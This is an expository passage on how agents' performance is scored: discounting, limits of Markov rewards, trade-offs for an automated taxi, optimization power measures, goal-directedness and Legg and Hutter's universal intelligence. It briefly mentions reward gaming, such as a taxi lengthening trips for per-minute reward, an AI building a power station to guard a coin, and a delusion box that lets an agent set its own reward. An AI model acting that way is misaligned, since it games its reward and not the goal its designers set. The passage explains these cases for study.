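The quick agent has a value of 0.9 for any γ, while the exploring agent has a value of 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰. The exploring agent gets 0.21 with γ = 0.95, but 0.94 with γ = 0.999, which is more than the quick agent. The two values are equal when γ is about 0.9983, which corresponds to looking about 600 cycles ahead.

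Discounting also changes when the vacuum robot should check the other square. Without discounting, the trip is worth 998q − 1 points, where q is the probability of dirt there. With γ = 0.95, the later points together count for only about 19, so the trip is worth about 19q − 1. The robot should then go only if the chance of dirt is above about 1 in 19, rather than 1 in 998.

Legg and Hutter avoid building a fixed horizon into their definition of intelligence because some task will always need a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They consider weighting the reward in cycle i by 1/i², so that an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, much as people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. But counted from the first cycle, this scheme puts over 99% of the weight on the first 80 cycles, so a quick agent would easily outscore a slower one.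 They finally drop discounting and only admit environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.

A sum also ignores how evenly the good and bad moments are spread over time. Russell and Norvig give the example of two cleaners who differ only in this way, one working steadily and the other in bursts. In *Intelligent Agents*, they call the choice between them a deep philosophical question, like the choice between a reckless life of highs and lows and a safe but humdrum one.

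Suppose the floor has ten squares. The steady robot keeps five of them clean at every step, and the other robot's floor alternates between ten clean squares and none. With one point per clean square, both robots average five points per step. Discounting breaks the tie, but for the wrong reason, since only the timing of the points makes a difference. If the first step has full weight and γ is 0.95, the steady robot scores 100, while the uneven one scores about 103 if it starts with a clean floor and about 97 if it starts with a dirty one.

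A designer who values steadiness can instead give fewer points for each additional clean square. If the score at each step is the square root of the number of clean squares, the steady robot averages 2.24 and the other 1.58. Squaring the number instead gives averages of 25 and 50, which reverses the preference. But neither formula distinguishes one long break from many short ones if the total number of clean and dirty steps is the same. To distinguish them, the score at one step has to depend on earlier steps.

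### What step-by-step rewards can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. How far this holds depends largely on what can affect the reward. The usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, does not depend on earlier history.

Besides the robot that should always move in the same direction, Abel and colleagues give an example of an inexpressible task with only two states and two actions. The agent should choose a different action in each state, either action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second, or the other way round.

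If the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, the reason is a matter of arithmetic. The reward in each state depends only on the action there, so the value of a policy is one number for its action in the first state plus another for its action in the second. Let V₁₂ be the value of choosing action 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and so on. Then

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂,

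because both sides contain the same four numbers. The two acceptable policies cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones, since their sum would then have to be larger.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They tried it on the grid with the fire, asking for very cautious behaviour near the flames. An agent trained on the resulting reward learned this behaviour, whereas one that earned +1 for the target and −1 for the fire learned slightly different behaviour. However, the designer needs to know the environment, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

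Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true. They start from preferences over histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, one can always define the reward at each step as the increase in utility that the step brings. But calculating that reward may require a memory of the whole history. For a Markov reward to be enough, preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, if we put the same step t in front of two histories, the difference in value between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), but it may not change in any other way. A Markov reward then exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and the utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h is

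u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The proof has a machine-checked version in the language Lean 4. The preferences determine the discount factor here, so it is not an extra assumption, and it may differ from step to step.

The two-state task breaks the fifth axiom. The agent should prefer action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2. The first action therefore reverses the agent's preference about what comes next, and a factor that is never negative cannot reverse a preference.

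Under these axioms, rewards have a fixed zero point, unlike utilities. One may multiply all rewards by the same positive number but not add a constant to them. If a taxi earned an extra point for every minute on the road, for example, it would have a reason to make journeys longer. But some additions are harmless. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and also aims to improve on the previous day's time. If improving earns reward but getting slower loses none, the best plan is to get slower and improve again repeatedly. To preserve the original goal, getting slower must lose as much reward as improving gains.

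### Adding memory to the state

The usual remedy for a reward that depends on the past is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. In the two-state task, one extra bit that records the agent's action in the first state is enough. A reward machine is a small device that does this more generally, by tracking what has happened so far and calculating the reward from that. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to noisy rewards, which the original machines could not represent because they always produce the same number in the same situation. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that, with a related device, some policy that depends only on the extended state is optimal for the original objective, so the agent needs no other memory.

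Memory also helps a score reflect attitudes to risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* compares a policy that reliably earns 5 points with one that earns either 11 or nothing, each with probability one half. The uncertain policy has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the reliable one. A utility function over final totals can represent this preference. For example, if utility is the square root of the total, the reliable policy has an expected utility of 2.24 and the uncertain one 1.66. But the paper proves that no Markov reward can reproduce such a preference in general, because the value of the next point depends on how many points the agent already has. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) therefore gives the agent a running total, called its stock, and shows that this makes a wider range of objectives possible.

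A longer record is not always better, because every extra item multiplies the number of states that the agent has to learn about.

Other tasks depend on what the agent could have done. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example "Always be able to return to the start". An agent can satisfy this without ever going back, so the path it takes does not show whether it has obeyed. The paper proves that Markov rewards typically cannot express such tasks either.

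Some training methods also depart from the plain expected sum by adding a bonus when the agent spreads its choices over several actions. If two actions are each worth 10, a common version of the bonus makes the choice between them worth about 10.69. This conflicts with Independence, under which a coin flip between two outcomes, each worth 10, is worth exactly 10. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying Independence only to chance events in the environment. The extra 0.69 is then the value of being able to choose. Pitis derives the exact size of the bonus from further axioms, one of which is admittedly strong, and treats whether an agent should value its own freedom of choice as a design decision.

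### Trade-offs in the automated taxi

The automated taxi should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable. Even if each of these could be measured perfectly, the taxi would still need a rule for combining them. Suppose one route is five minutes quicker than another but raises the probability of a serious crash by 1 in 10 million. The saved time exactly offsets the extra risk if a crash is as bad as a delay of 50 million minutes, or about 95 years. A taxi that takes the quicker route treats a crash as less bad than that, and one that takes the slower route treats it as worse. The taxi's choices therefore imply limits on the exchange rate between time and safety, even if the designer never wrote one down.

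The simplest rule is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. A weight only has meaning relative to the units of its score, since measuring delay in seconds instead of minutes and keeping the same weight would make time 60 times as important. The weights also fix the trade-offs between scores, so a minute saved always makes up for the same amount of discomfort.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that this is the only rule that fits. If each aim has its own Markov reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce the overall ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum. Apart from special cases, such as when one aim decides everything, the other rules in this table therefore need something more:

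| Rule | For the taxi | Does one Markov reward suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A minute of delay counts as much as a fixed amount of risk | Yes |
| Strict priority | Compare safety first, and speed only if safety is equal | No |
| Worst score | Judge the taxi by whichever aim it serves least well | No |
| Thresholds | Count how many aims reach an acceptable level | No |
| Constraint | Maximise profit, provided that safety reaches a certain level | No |

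Under the worst-score rule, the right action depends on what has happened so far. For instance, a taxi that has been fast but uncomfortable should now attend to comfort, while one that has been slow but comfortable should speed up.

Several rewards can express more than one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some set of rewards can pick out any collection of policies that each always take the same action in a given state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that living things have several rewards. A body has lethal limits, so a drive such as thirst sets a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximise, and the paper concludes that no single reward can represent it. This seems too strong for one drive alone, since a reward of 1 for staying within the limits and 0 for leaving them would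 represent it. The difficulty comes when an animal has to weigh one drive against others.

Bowling and colleagues, who use the example of a taxi between an airport and a university, reply that any goal that needs several rewards breaks at least one of their axioms. This may count against the goal or against the axioms, depending on the case.

Giving safety strict priority violates Continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. If a crash is that bad, no odds make a risk of crashing exactly as good as a slow but safe journey, so no single number can represent the preference. They show that a pair of numbers can represent it if the other axioms hold. The taxi first compares the probability of staying safe and uses the second number only to break ties.

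This rule is extremely demanding, though it may sound like what people mean by "safety first". A taxi that followed it would accept any delay to reduce the risk of a crash by one in a trillion, and would never leave the garage if that were the safest place. Taxi riders evidently accept some risk to get somewhere. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function presupposes that all outcomes can be compared and measured on a common scale. In this case, riders seem to make the comparison, even if they would rather not put a number on it.

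A constraint breaks Independence even though it looks more reasonable, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small abstract example. To see this with the taxi, suppose it must maximise expected profit while keeping the probability of a traffic offence at or below 10%. A lawful plan earns 10 with no risk, and a reckless plan earns 20 with a 15% risk. The taxi should choose the lawful plan, because the reckless one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the taxi first tosses a coin and, on heads, stays in the garage and earns nothing. The reckless plan then has a 7.5% risk and an expected profit of 10, while the lawful plan has an expected profit of 5. Both are within the limit, so the taxi should now prefer to drive recklessly on tails.

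## Measuring how unlikely a good outcome was without the agent

If both squares are clean from the start, a vacuum robot that never moves scores 2,000 points over 1,000 steps, the same as a robot with the simple cleaning policy. A performance measure records how good the outcome was, but an agent deserves little credit for an outcome that would have happened anyway. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how improbable an outcome that good would have been without the agent.

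### Optimization power in bits

The method needs a preference ordering and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did not act. One adds up the default probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one that came about. The optimization power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default).

Each extra bit halves the probability, so 10 bits correspond to about one chance in a thousand and 20 bits to about one in a million. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities are often tiny. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

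Suppose there are eight possible states, all equally likely by default:

| State reached | Default probability of doing at least as well | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 bits |

The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot's optimization power is 11 bits. If the room had an even chance of being tidy anyway, the robot's optimization power would be 1 bit.

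When an action can lead to several outcomes, the post averages their scores, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. Suppose each square in the vacuum world has an even chance of starting dirty, and that more clean squares are better. Without a robot, both squares are clean with probability 1/4, so a robot that always cleans both scores 2 bits. A motionless robot also scores 2 bits when both squares start clean, but it averages about 0.7 bits.

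That average is still above zero, because every outcome except the worst has a positive score. In the eight-state example, chance alone produces an average score of about 1.1 bits. One remedy is to count only the change in score between two states, so an agent that moves the world from the fourth-best state to the best gains 2 bits.

Scores for independent tasks add up. An agent that scores 2 bits on one task and 3 on another has done something that would happen by default with probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits. But a machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits for solving it once and 6 for solving it twice, even though it hasn't become more capable. One reader of Yudkowsky's post therefore suggested separating the bits a system produces on a particular occasion from the number it is expected to produce each time.

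### Inferring an agent from the outcome

Optimization power also measures how surprising an outcome would be without an agent, so Yudkowsky regards a high score as strong evidence of one. This only works if the preferences are not made up afterwards. After 30 coin tosses, someone could say that an agent wanted exactly the sequence that came up and credit that agent with 30 bits of optimization power. But specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits, so assuming an agent does not shorten the description of the result. For Yudkowsky, assuming an agent is justified only if describing what it wants and how powerful it is makes the whole account of events shorter.

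He adds that there must be no better explanation that leaves out the agent. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. The same applies to the motionless robot that is optimal under a measure rewarding inaction, because "it does nothing" explains its behaviour as well as "it wants to do nothing".

A high score can be evidence against an agent's involvement. If we know that any agent able to affect the outcome would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no such agent was involved, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. As another reader pointed out, we have to compare how likely the actual outcome is with an agent and without one.

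### The size of the outcome space

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong described an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. A printer limited to ten digits can print 10¹⁰ different numbers, so the agent scores about 33 bits if they are all equally likely by default. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores about 66 bits for the same obvious choice.

A small outcome space causes the opposite problem. Suppose an AI's only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast power station around the Sun to keep checking that the coin is gone.

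The printer's extra bits come from treating all numbers as equally likely. If each printer would print 0 one time in a thousand without the agent, both agents would score about 10 bits. A more extreme example, from the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is a ranking with "the laws of physics continue to hold" at the top, followed by a huge number of ways they might break. If we treat all outcomes as equally likely, anything looks like a superb optimizer, since the laws of physics do hold. If we use realistic default probabilities, the score is about zero.

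A realistic default therefore answers much of this objection. The coin-vaporising AI still scores low, but that seems right, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway. The power station shows how much effort the AI made, but optimization power doesn't measure effort.

### Easy tasks with high scores

A reader called Toby raised a different objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. It involves two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all zeros and all ones are correct. If every output is equally likely by default, either answer scores 9,999,999 bits. The second task is to produce a music file that sounds nice. More outputs qualify, so the score is lower. With a million times as many correct outputs, it would be about 20 bits lower. Yet the second task is much harder than the first, which takes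 only a few lines of code.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it, and so do most of the problem-solving without noticing. An agent that could only try outputs at random and learn whether each was right would find the first task harder. The second might be trivial to a mind that sings music files as easily as people hum. In his view, how impressive a solution seems to people is a more complicated notion, which one should define in terms of optimization power.

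This is a fair reply if the aim is to measure how narrow a target the agent has hit. But it means accepting that a higher score does not make a task harder for any particular agent. A reader of Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) illustrated the problem by comparing subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. If each problem has exactly one correct answer of 100 bits, a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and solving either scores 100 bits. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, but nobody knows a method that solves all such logical problems quickly.

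The score doesn't measure physical effort either. In the discussion of John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), a reader imagines a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left-hand column and a third in the top row. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten identical rocks in separate holes. If all are equally likely by default, each of the three arrangements scores about 44 bits, even though lifting the rocks to the top row takes far more work than putting them in the bottom row.

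The same reader notes that typing 100 digits of one's own choice picks out one possibility in 10¹⁰⁰, or about 332 bits. Ending up with exactly a trillion dollars, out of all whole-dollar amounts up to a trillion, is only about 40 bits.

Wentworth answered that energy matters because it is limited and an agent could use it for other things. Lifting the rocks uses up energy that could have improved something else. The measure can account for this loss, but only if the description of the outcome and the agent's preferences both cover much more of the world than the wall.

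Yudkowsky does not equate optimization power with intelligence, which he calls "efficient cross-domain optimization" and which also depends on the resources an agent uses.

### Where the default comes from

Most of these answers rely on having the right default distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes it as our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act, or if we take some default action. But Altair (2012) points out in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* that it is often unclear what this means. We could imagine that the agent's matter is gone, that it is present but inactive, or that the agent never existed. For instance, a guard asleep at a gate may still deter burglars, while an empty gate does not. Altair finds it easier to imagine the absence of an AI in a box than that of evolution or a forest fire.

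One suggestion under Altair's post is to replace the agent's output with random noise. If an AI acts on the world only through a one-gigabit connection, every signal it could send would have the same default probability. This compares an agent with other ways of using the same body or connection, so a paralysed person does not score lower just for being unable to raise an arm. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. For example, a car with random controls hits things. If random driving wrecked the car 1,023 times out of 1,024, leaving it parked would score 10 bits just because the car stayed intact.

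Removing the agent while leaving the rest of the world unchanged can also be difficult. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can't predict the turns, but you are confident you will arrive. As a default, you might imagine the friend turning at random. If there are ten junctions with three exits each and only one route works, the chance of arriving is 1 in 59,049, and the friend scores about 16 bits.

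This default differs from what you actually believe, because you know that the friend is heading for the airport and so expect to arrive whichever way the friend turns first. Calculating the default means ignoring this fact while keeping everything else you know, such as the layout of the roads. That is easy enough with a driver in a car, but in general you need to know which part of the world is the agent before you can leave it out, so you cannot use the measure alone to find agents.

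Armstrong noticed a related problem. A complete description of a final state includes whether the agent is in it, so a tidy room with a robot and a tidy room without one are different states. To say that the first would have been unlikely by default, we have to ignore this difference and decide which others to ignore.

The score also depends on what the observer knows. If we become more confident that the room would have stayed untidy and lower the default probability of a tidy room from 1/2048 to one in a million, the robot's score rises from 11 to 20 bits, although its behavior hasn't changed. If we are certain that an untidy room can never tidy itself, the score is infinite. Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disliked this because they wanted optimization to be a fact about the world, not about someone's beliefs.

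One reply was to prepare the same messy room with and without the robot and record what happens. This makes the default less dependent on opinion. But accurately measuring a 1/2048 chance of a tidy room would take many thousands of trials, and many important events cannot be repeated at all.

Another reader argued that finding the right default is the entire problem. The default distribution has to reflect that a taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, but knowing how likely each result is in each place already answers much of the question that optimization power was meant to answer.

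### Taking the size of improvements into account

Optimization power depends only on how outcomes are ranked. In the eight-state example, the second-best state scores 2 bits whether the best state is slightly better or vastly better. *How to measure optimisation power* makes a similar point about an AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better. One reader replied that this may be a feature of the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first bit gets an agent to 0.99, and another 100 bits can add no more than 0.01.

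There have been several attempts to use utilities instead of a ranking, including one by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They measure each utility relative to that of the worst outcome, then calculate the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the eight states have utilities from 0 to 7, the best state supplies 7 of the 28 points, or a quarter, which gives 2 bits.

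This measure depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome cannot happen. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the best state's score rises to almost 3 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, but under their formula the score approaches that of Yudkowsky's original measure. The formula also fails on the example that motivated it. They wanted the second best of three outcomes to score higher when it is almost as good as the best, but the formula always gives it 0 bits because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

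Altair had suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by the absolute value of current expected utility. The result doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it does depend on the zero point. An increase from 10 to 11 counts as 0.1, but if we add 90 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 100 to 101 and counts as 0.01. Altair defended a natural zero, the point at which an agent has no resources and can do nothing, although von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no natural zero.

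Wentworth connected utilities with bits in another way, through the length of descriptions. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely messages, as Morse code does with the letter "e", and an outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. For a finite set of outcomes, we can turn any utility function u into a probability distribution by making P(x) proportional to 2 to the power of u(x). The description length of x is then

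−log₂ P(x) = c − u(x),

where c is the same for every outcome. Maximising expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimising the expected length of the description. For someone who wants a house, a pile of lumber has a long description in this code and a finished house has a short one.

Wentworth also splits the expected length into the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is, and a term that measures how far the actual probabilities are from P. An agent that maximises utility can thus be seen as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model of it.

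However, these bits do not provide a fixed scale. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Their descriptions take about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits, so going from the worst to the best saves 4 bits. Doubling all the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged but increases the saving to 8 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the bits saved are just units of utility.

### Six conditions and what they imply

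Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It should compare the default distribution with the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and satisfy six conditions:

1. The score changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
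4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. If the agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely it is to choose each.

They also wanted the measure to reveal something that expected utility does not, much as Claude Shannon's measure of information revealed something new about probabilities. They proved that the six conditions make this almost impossible.

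The sixth condition means that the score of an action is an average of scores for individual outcomes. By the fifth, these scores rank gambles exactly as the utilities do, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they must be the same utilities with a different unit and zero point. The fourth condition sets the zero at the default, which leaves only the unit to choose. For example, one can divide the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst outcomes:

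score = (E_action[u] − E_default[u]) / (u_best − u_worst).

This measure meets all six conditions as long as some outcomes are better than others, but for any one task it ranks the actions exactly as expected utility does. Readers had suggested counting standard deviations above the default, which has much the same effect.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three outcomes, each with a default probability of 1/3 and with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, because the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/3. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2, but it scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, an average of 0.79 bits.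 The gamble therefore scores higher, even though its expected utility is below the default of 2.33.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, suggested giving up the sixth condition. His proposal starts with how much an action disturbs the default distribution, for better or worse. The agent gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility as much, and any disturbance beyond that counts as wasted.

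MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let d be the default distribution and q any other distribution with at least the same expected utility as the agent's action. The score is the smallest possible value of

Σ d(x) · log₂( d(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. When an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative and depends on the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

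To match an expected utility of 3 in the example, it is enough to change the default probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This costs

⅓ · log₂ 2 + ⅓ · log₂ 1 + ⅓ · log₂ ⅔ ≈ 0.14 bits.

Guaranteeing the middle outcome changes the probabilities much more drastically, but earns only these 0.14 bits. The gamble scores about −0.02. The measures compare as follows:

| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure | Gain divided by range | Garrabrant's measure |
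|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the default as it is | 2.33 | 0.72 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Guarantee the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.17 | 0.14 bits |
| Gamble evenly on worst and best | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.08 | −0.02 bits |
| Guarantee the best outcome | 4 | 1.58 bits | 0.42 | infinite |

Garrabrant's measure ranks the actions correctly and satisfies the first five conditions. Its values are not just expected utility in other units, but it has no scores for individual outcomes that could be averaged to score an action. The infinite value in the last row is also awkward. Only a distribution that makes the best outcome certain can match that action, and the formula treats ruling out an outcome that was possible by default as an infinite disturbance. An agent that is certain to get the best outcome therefore scores infinity whether that outcome's default probability was 1/3 or one in a million.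 Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give 1.58 bits here, as in Yudkowsky's version.

The conditions are open to dispute. For someone who wants a high income, a dull job may pay better than robbing a stranger and getting away with it. The fifth condition then gives the job the higher score, even if the robbery is harder to carry out. MacDermott answered that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Whether that is right depends on what the measure is for. Someone who wants to know how dangerous a system could be may care more about what it can accomplish than about whether it chose the best-paid option.

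### Comparing behaviour with random choices

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues score an agent's behaviour instead of the outcome. For each level of expected utility the agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take the policy among these that best predicts the agent's actions, and compare its predictions with those of a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.

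In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score. If the mouse cannot affect whether it gets the cheese, it scores 0 for that goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable, although they mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

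With a uniformly random policy as the baseline, we don't have to decide what the world would be like without the mouse, but we still have to decide which actions count as options. Longer tasks also allow higher scores. A perfect mouse can score 1 bit on a single choice between left and right, and up to 10 bits on ten such choices.

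## Combining performance across many environments

The simple vacuum robot gets a perfect score in its two-square world, but it would be useless almost anywhere else, and few people would call it intelligent. The chess computer Deep Blue performed a much harder task but had the same limitation. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Their measure, universal intelligence, therefore combines an agent's performance in many environments.

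### From expert definitions to a wide range of goals

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. W. F. Dearborn called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", W. V. Bingham the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own culture. In nearly all these definitions, someone deals with an environment and succeeds or profits there, which implies a goal. The emphasis on learning and new situations implies that the person does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter summed this up by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

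Other definitions of intelligence list mental abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, mentions reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities and, like Russell and Norvig, judge the agent by its results. They therefore do not need to list abilities, and a machine may succeed by means that people lack.

The agent also has to find out what the goal is. One can explain a task to a person, but not to a dog or to most machines, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do. In their "Two Coins Game", the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing two is right 81% of the time and guessing one only 18%. An agent that does not know about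 the bias has to discover it from the results. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, as in animal tests, a low score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

### The formula term by term

V(π, μ) is the total reward an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap each environment's total reward at 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

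The environments must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each possible next percept. They can still involve chance. For example, a short program can assign a probability of one half to each side of a fair coin, even though it can't predict the tosses. Without this restriction, some environments would have no finite description, and no computer could run a test in them. Legg and Hutter know of no physical law that violates the restriction. Even if one did, they expect an agent that can handle a wide range of computable environments to still do well in the real universe.

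There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle when test-takers have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and continues with 58. An agent in an unknown environment faces a similar problem, because many hypotheses fit what it has observed.

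The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given description on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2 to the power of −K(μ). Universal intelligence is the weighted sum

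Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments. The reference machine is of a type on which no complete program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights, and so the highest possible score, from exceeding 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 5, 8 and 20 bits, and two agents:

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist scores | This adds | Specialist scores | This adds |
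|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.01875 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 0.00391 | 0.4 | 0.00156 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.00000095 |
| Total | | | 0.0203 | | 0.00000095 |

Scoring 0.6 in the 5-bit environment adds about 0.019, while a perfect score in the 20-bit one adds about 0.000001. The specialist would need perfect scores in almost 20,000 different 20-bit environments to match the 0.019.

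Each environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent can score perfectly by doing nothing. A simple environment can also be difficult, as in Go, where the rules are much shorter than a program that plays well.

### Ranking agents from random to AIXI

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter compare several agents by asking which regularities each can exploit:

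| Agent | How it chooses actions | A simple task it fails to master |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Every action is equally likely | Almost any |
| Deep Blue | Plays chess | Almost any except chess |
| Basic learner | Usually picks the action that has earned most after the current observation | Alternating between two actions |
| Learner with memory | Does the same, but takes account of the last two steps | Climbing a slide |
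| Learner that looks ahead | Also adds up the next two expected rewards | Tasks that need longer memory or planning |

The three learners take a random action 10% of the time so that they keep discovering new things. The basic learner beats Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, whereas chess has a tiny weight. But unlike a learner with memory, it cannot learn to alternate between "up" and "down", because its table doesn't record its last action.

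The playground slide tests planning. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest and earn 2^(−k−4), or climb and earn nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does. Sliding in cycle k earns 2^(−k). An agent that rests forever from cycle 1 earns 1/16 in total. One that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, because climbing earns nothing immediately, but looking two rewards ahead is enough to see that climbing is better.

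AIXI, the idealised agent from Ring and Orseau's study of the delusion box, achieves the highest possible score if it starts from the weights in the formula and maximises expected reward. This result is not independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI.

The ranking of the simpler agents is better evidence because it agrees with most people's judgement, though the argument for it is informal. Legg and Hutter reason that a learner with a longer memory can adapt to anything a simpler one can. But that learner also has more table entries to fill in, so it may learn more slowly where a short memory would be enough.

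A very low score does not always show a lack of ability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the lowest possible score belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that uses the same abilities to get as little reward as possible.

Legg and Hutter do not know where people would come in the ranking. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and that specialisation may be of little help with arbitrary symbols.

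### A goal inside the environment

The formula has no separate term for the goal. Each environment determines when the agent receives a reward, which arrives as part of the agent's percept. Universal intelligence therefore scores the agent's inputs, while Russell and Norvig's performance measure scores the states of the environment. If a computable environment contains a delusion box that lets the agent set its own reward, any reward the agent gets by using the box counts fully toward its score.

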